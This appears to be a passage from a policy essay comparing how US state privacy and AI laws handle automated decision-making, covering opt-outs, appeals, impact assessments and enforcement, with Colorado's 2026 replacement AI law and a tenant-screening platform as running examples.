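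An appeal in California can still be better for the person refused than Minnesota's right. The applicant with the ten-year-old eviction could explain what had happened and ask the reviewer to weigh it differently, without first having to find an error in the data. Her appeal might fail, but someone with the power to change the result would have to consider it.

A business does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal when it uses ADMT solely to assess someone's ability to perform for hiring or admission decisions, or solely to allocate work or pay. In both cases, the technology must work for the business's purpose and must not unlawfully discriminate. The exemptions do not cover promotion, dismissal or expulsion, so workers have stronger rights when a business uses ADMT to dismiss them than applicants have when it uses ADMT to reject them.

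The effect of the hiring exemption depends on what counts as proof that a tool works. Elsewhere, the regulations describe an employer that records job interviews and lets emotion-recognition software decide whom to hire. That employer might have trouble showing that the software measures ability to do the job. But the exemption does not require an outside test, and a rejected applicant, with only the notice and the right of access, would have little evidence to challenge the employer's claim.

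### How AI bills took over the category

A general law on AI needs some way to exclude spellcheckers and film recommendations. The privacy laws already had one, the concept of a "consequential decision", and state legislators began using it in AI bills. In *U.S. State AI Legislation* (2024), Rice, Francis and Lamont found that legislators' main approach was to regulate AI used in consequential decisions.

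Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the leading example, and Rice, Lamont and Francis analysed it in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The act defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on the provision or denial of services such as housing, lending or health care. The privacy laws use the same phrase without "material". The act also covered decisions about the cost and terms of these services, but it is unclear whether the privacy laws do.

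Colorado's act used the borrowed category to impose duties on companies whether or not anyone made a request, whereas a privacy law's opt-out takes effect only when a person asks. Developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact. People who received an adverse decision were to get reasons, a chance to correct their data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human.

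### The end of Colorado's 2024 act

None of these duties ever took effect. The legislature postponed the act, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled it out as "excessive State regulation" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to have the act declared unconstitutional, and the US Department of Justice intervened in support of xAI. The act was due to start on June 30, but on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

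Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the new law's contents to a bipartisan committee that the state set up amid concern about overregulation. Colorado's legislators had been trying to revise the 2024 act since its passage, so the lawsuit cannot fully explain the replacement. Even Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

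The new law drops the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies. Wilson Sonsini's *Colorado Legislature Repeals and Replaces Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes it as a "transparency-based framework". The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as California's duties. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay it. As of November 20, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, still treated January 1 as the deadline.

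Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is in some ways closer to privacy law than the act it replaced. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT) instead of "high-risk" AI, takes its definition of personal data from the state's privacy law, and directs people to that law's procedure for correcting data. It also uses the privacy law's definition of a consumer, but adds employees and job applicants.

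A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses ADMT in the decision, and a prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and to explain how to get more information. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and can request "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the primary evidence, and not default to the system's output.

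These guarantees are weaker than they appear. A landlord that refuses thousands of applicants could argue that reviewing each refusal is not commercially reasonable. People can correct the facts behind a score but not the score itself. The new law also contains no opt-out, although people covered by Colorado's privacy law can still use the one in that law.

### "Materially influence" and "replace"

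Colorado's new law covers technology whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. California asks whether software has taken a human's place. Colorado asks whether it has made a difference, even if a human made the final decision. The tests give different answers for the rental platform:

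| How the platform decides | California | Colorado's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | Covered | Covered |
| Employee approves the result at a glance | Covered | Covered |
| Employee weighs the score with the rest of the file and can overrule it | Not covered | Covered if the score affected the outcome |
| Employee has the score but ignores it | Not covered | Not covered |

The case of the careful employee is likely to be common, since many companies use software to advise staff. California's test gives those companies a reason to train reviewers and let them overrule the software, but also a reason to exaggerate what the reviewers do. Colorado's test largely removes the reason to exaggerate, because adding a reviewer does not exempt the system from the law.

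It is hard to show that the output affected the outcome, because a company could say that it would have refused the applicant anyway. The definition makes this defence harder by including ranking, scoring and other ways of "meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". Under that wording, a score that moved an application to the bottom of the pile should be enough. Colorado's attorney general can also adopt rules that create presumptions about material influence, so applicants might not have to prove what an employee was thinking.

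Colorado's law is broader in other ways. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it has no size threshold and applies to non-profits, while California's rules bind only businesses covered by the CCPA, whose revenue threshold is now about $28 million. California's rules cover only decisions to provide or deny a service, but Colorado's law also covers worse terms that are likely to limit someone's access to it, such as a deposit an applicant cannot afford.

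Colorado's privacy law exempts banks, but the new law has no such general exemption. From January, a bank that refuses someone a loan partly because of its credit model will have to explain the model's role and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review. If the notices that federal credit law already requires contain the same information, the bank does not have to send a separate one.

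## Data protection assessments and enforcement

Opt-outs and appeals help only the people who use them, but companies must assess risky processing whether or not anyone complains. A company has to write down what it does with people's data, what good that does and whom it could hurt. Most of the state laws call this document a data protection assessment.

### What triggers an assessment

Francis lists four usual triggers for an assessment: targeted advertising, the sale of personal data, the processing of sensitive data, and profiling that presents a reasonably foreseeable risk of substantial injury. For profiling, the Code of Virginia's *Data protection assessments* lists the relevant risks as unfair or deceptive treatment, unlawful disparate impact, financial, physical or reputational injury, offensive intrusion into someone's private life, and other substantial injury. Disparate impact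 occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Virginia also requires an assessment for any other processing that presents a heightened risk of harm.

The profiling trigger is broader than the profiling opt-out in two ways. It covers profiling outside the list of consequential decisions, so a shop that profiles customers to decide who gets a discount might have to assess the practice even though nobody has a right to opt out of it. It also applies regardless of who makes the final decision, so a landlord cannot avoid the assessment by having an employee approve each score.

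Utah's and Iowa's laws, as enacted, require no assessments. In other states, older systems may be exempt. Virginia's duty covers processing activities "created or generated after January 1, 2023", and Connecticut's original duty covers those after July 1 of that year. A landlord still running a model from 2022 could argue that it never has to assess the model. Retraining the model or feeding it new kinds of data probably creates a new activity, but the statutes do not settle the point.

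### Weighing benefits against risks

Virginia and Connecticut word the test almost identically. The controller must identify the direct and indirect benefits of the processing to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public, and weigh them against the potential risks to the consumer's rights, as reduced by safeguards. It must also consider whether it uses de-identified data, what consumers would reasonably expect, the context of the processing, and its relationship with the consumers whose data it processes.

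In its assessment, the rental platform that scores applicants with its own model could list benefits such as faster answers for applicants, less unpaid rent, and perhaps a flat for someone a prejudiced letting agent would have turned away. The risks would include confusing an applicant with a namesake who was evicted, penalising people for very old debts, and giving systematically lower scores to a protected group. The platform could reduce these risks by matching records on date of birth as well as name, ignoring evictions after some number of years, comparing scores across groups, and letting staff overrule the model. It would then have to judge whether the benefits outweighed the remaining risks.

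That last step is the weak one because the statutes give no scale for comparing benefit with harm. Most of the benefit goes to the platform and its landlords, while the harm falls on the people it refuses. The company also judges its own product. Both statutes refer to safeguards that "can be employed", so a lenient assessor might count a precaution the company has not taken.

Comparing scores across groups is difficult because the platform may not know its applicants' race and would normally need consent to process such data. The Connecticut General Assembly partly addressed this problem in 2025. The state's privacy duties no longer restrict profiling that a company needs to detect or correct bias in consequential decisions, if the company protects the data, deletes it afterwards and does not share it with third parties. The same act makes evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it,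 relevant to claims under the state's discrimination law, so a company that never tested its model may have to explain why.

### Who sees the result

Neither state's assessment section forbids processing when the risks outweigh the benefits. The platform could conclude in its assessment that its model does more harm than good and still use it. That would be unwise, because other parts of the law prohibit unlawful discrimination, and the assessment would show that the company knew of the danger.

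In Virginia and Connecticut, the attorney general can demand an assessment only if it is relevant to an investigation. Both states exempt assessments from their freedom of information laws, and a company that hands one over does not lose attorney-client privilege. A rejected applicant has no right to read the assessment of the model used to reject her.

Keeping assessments confidential has some merit, because a company that expects to publish its assessment has a reason to leave out the worst risks. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, two advocacy groups that graded the state laws, think the greater danger is that assessments nobody outside the company reads become "internal box-checking exercises". They cite research by the law scholar Ari Waldman on assessments under the GDPR, and want companies to publish at least a summary. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the attorney general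 could still see the full version. The groups also want assessments to cover older processing that is still going on, and to explain why the company rejected alternatives to profiling.

### Connecticut's impact assessments

Connecticut has added a separate impact assessment for profiling used to make a consequential decision. It applies to processing activities created or generated on or after August 1, 2026, and must cover, as far as the controller reasonably knows:

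1. the purpose, intended uses, context and benefits of the profiling;
2. any known or foreseeable heightened risk of harm, and what the company has done to reduce it;
3. the main categories of data that go in, and the outputs;
4. the main categories of data used to customise the profiling, if any;
5. any metrics used to evaluate performance, and known limitations;
6. any transparency measures, such as telling people about the profiling; and
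7. monitoring and user safeguards after deployment.

This list is more useful than the general balancing test for examining an algorithm because it requires particular facts. An investigator could compare the stated inputs with the data the model actually uses. Oddly, the list does not require the company to weigh the benefits against the risks. A tenant-scoring model would probably also need the ordinary assessment, which does require this.

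The fifth item requires a company to report any metrics it uses but doesn't require it to use them, so a company that has never measured its error rate could comply by saying so. If it bought the software, it may also know little about the inputs, though the act requires processors to supply the information a controller needs for its assessments.

Business groups opposed the original bill, and legislators narrowed it before it passed. The final version dropped the impact-assessment requirement for decisions about essential goods and services, according to *Amended Data Privacy Expansion Adopted* by CBIA, a Connecticut business association. Exemptions leave housing as one of the main fields covered, as they do for the opt-out.

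### Delaware's rules from 2027

Delaware's 2026 amendments take effect on January 1, 2027. They add a requirement that controllers conduct impact assessments for profiling "on a regular basis", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. McDermott's *Delaware joins the “fun,” amends state consumer privacy law* says the assessment must, among other things, evaluate risks to consumers and describe safeguards.

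Delaware's law will apply to companies with data on 10,000 residents, but it will require ordinary data protection assessments only from those with data on 50,000, nearly 5 per cent of the state's population. That threshold is down from 100,000. A letting platform with 20,000 Delaware applicants would have to honour opt-outs but not write an ordinary assessment. Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* mentions a volume threshold for the profiling assessment too.

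Delaware also addressed companies that sell scores for others to use. Before a controller gives a third party a "report" for use in a consequential decision, the two must sign a contract. In the contract, the third party must promise to tell people about any adverse action based on the report, describe the personal data it relied on, and tell them they can request human review where technically feasible. These rules protect employees and job applicants, whom the rest of the law leaves out. However, they exempt scores that count as consumer reports if companies disclose them in compliance with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which probably excludes most tenant-screening scores.

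### California's risk assessments

As Francis notes, the CCPA originally had no assessment duty. Regulations finalised in 2025 added one. A business must carry out a risk assessment before it sells or shares personal information, processes sensitive information, or uses ADMT for a significant decision. The duty also covers some automated inferences about workers, job applicants and students, and the use of personal information to train certain systems, including those for facial recognition.

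The assessment must state a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too general. It must describe the data, how the business collects and keeps it, the logic of any ADMT, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. It must also record whether the business will go ahead and who approved the assessment. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the deadline is December 31, 2027. The business must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change.

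From April 2028, California businesses must report to the state's privacy agency how many assessments they have carried out, whether or not they are under investigation, and an executive must attest to the information. The agency and the attorney general can also demand the full documents. The regulations describe the goal of the assessments as restricting or prohibiting processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, but they do not automatically ban such processing.

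| | Connecticut | Delaware | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiling covered | Used to make a consequential decision | In furtherance of an automated consequential decision | ADMT used for a significant decision, and some other profiling |
| Start | Activities from August 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026; existing processing by the end of 2027 |
| Updates | No schedule in the statute | "On a regular basis" | Every three years, and after material changes |
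| Does a careful human reviewer remove the duty? | No | Open to argument | Often, because the technology is then not ADMT |

The last row matters most for the rental platform. If an employee really weighs each application and can overrule the score, California may not require an assessment of the model, unless another trigger applies. Connecticut requires one anyway. Connecticut's approach seems better because a biased score can mislead even a conscientious employee, and the assessment is meant to find the bias before that happens.

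### Penalties and time to cure

Under the Washington framework, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Breaching them usually counts as a violation of the state's law on unfair and deceptive practices, and most states set penalties of up to $7,500 per violation.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At up to $7,500 per violation, a platform that wrongly ignored 1,000 opt-out requests could face a penalty of up to $7.5 million if the court counted each request. Failing to write one assessment could count as a single violation, and the $7,500 maximum may well be less than a lawyer would charge to write the assessment.

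Many laws also give companies a cure period, in which they can fix an alleged violation and avoid a lawsuit. In Virginia it is 30 days, according to Counsel Stack's *Enforcement; civil penalty; expenses*, a copy of the enforcement section. Francis sorted the nineteen laws in force or awaiting their start dates in December 2025:

| Must the attorney general offer time to cure? | States |
|---|---|
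| Yes, with no end date | Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia |
| Yes, until a set date | Minnesota |
| Yes, if a cure is possible, until a set date | Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, New Hampshire, New Jersey |
| No, or only at the enforcer's discretion | California, Maryland, Montana, Oregon, Rhode Island |

By the end of July 2026, the right to cure had expired in all six states that set an end date, leaving eight of these states with a permanent right. Cure periods work well for mistakes a company can fix, such as a broken opt-out link, but poorly for assessments. A company that never assessed its model could wait for the attorney general's notice before writing the assessment, even though an assessment is meant to find problems before the model is used to refuse anyone. An attorney general could reply that a late assessment does not cure the earlier failure.

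### The Texas suit

In January 2025, Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity over the collection and sale of driving data on more than 45 million Americans. Francis calls this the first lawsuit under a state comprehensive privacy law, though California had already brought and settled an enforcement case against the delivery company DoorDash.

Texas alleged that Arity paid app developers to include software that tracked people's phones, and that insurers used the resulting data when setting prices. The state accused the companies of violating its privacy law by failing to tell people properly about the collection and sale of their data, and by processing precise location, a form of sensitive data, without consent. It also brought claims under its data broker and insurance laws.

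A driving score that raises someone's premium is a form of profiling, so similar facts might support a claim about the profiling opt-out or a missing assessment. Texas had easier claims available, because an attorney general can show fairly simply that a company never asked for consent. Proving that an assessment gave too little weight to a risk would take experts and access to the model.

Official reporting has also focused on other parts of the laws. Connecticut's attorney general published a report in February 2024 on the first six months of enforcement there. Francis cites its recommendation to narrow the exemptions for whole organisations, and EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund cite its recommendation to widen the definition of biometric data, but neither change would improve assessments.

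### Failing grades and the case for uniform rules

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund scored the nineteen laws enacted by the end of 2024 out of 100. None received an A. California came first with a B+ and Maryland second with a B-, while nine states got an F: Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Virginia, Indiana, Tennessee, Utah and Iowa. (EPIC's *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws* (2026) gives the number as eight, but the scorecard lists nine.)

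The grades depend little on how a law treats algorithms. The scorecard gives most weight to limits on data collection, strong public enforcement and rulemaking, and individuals' right to sue. Virginia therefore gets only 11 points even though its profiling opt-out has no exception for human review, and Minnesota gets a C- despite its right to contest decisions, which the two groups praise. The scores predate the amendments in Connecticut and Delaware. EPIC (2026) welcomed Delaware's changes, including new rights for people whom companies profile.

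The groups object most strongly to leaving enforcement to attorneys general instead of letting individuals sue. They argue that attorneys general have broad mandates and too few staff to police so much data collection, and that people who use a service are best placed to notice a problem. They cite Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law, which lets individuals sue. A case under that law led Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, to stop selling its face database to private companies.

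Businesses fear that in private suits, damages for each affected person would add up so quickly that they would have to settle weak claims. Most laws on the Washington framework say that a violation cannot support a private suit under the act "or under any other law". When New Jersey left out those last words in 2024, industry groups complained of uncertainty, and Governor Phil Murphy said in a statement that the law created no right to sue.

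A right to sue would probably help enforce opt-outs more than assessments. A rental applicant knows if a landlord ignored her opt-out, but she has no way of knowing whether the landlord assessed its model, so she would struggle even to begin a case about a missing assessment unless companies had to publish summaries of them.

Industry also argues for uniformity. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, told a Minnesota legislator in 2024 that each new concept or definition could confuse consumers and "significantly increase compliance costs for businesses". The complaint is fair for thresholds and definitions, which differ for no obvious reason. It is weaker for assessments, because Virginia and Connecticut both accept one written for another law if its scope and effect are similar enough. A company could therefore reuse much of one thorough assessment in several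 states.

Congress could impose uniformity by overriding the state laws. The effect of the proposed SECURE Data Act, or any federal privacy bill, on assessments would depend on its preemption clause, which determines which state rules the federal law displaces. A clause covering every state rule on the same subject could end Connecticut's and Delaware's impact assessments even if the federal law did not replace them. A federal law that only set minimum requirements would leave those assessments in place, but companies would still have to deal with differences among the states.
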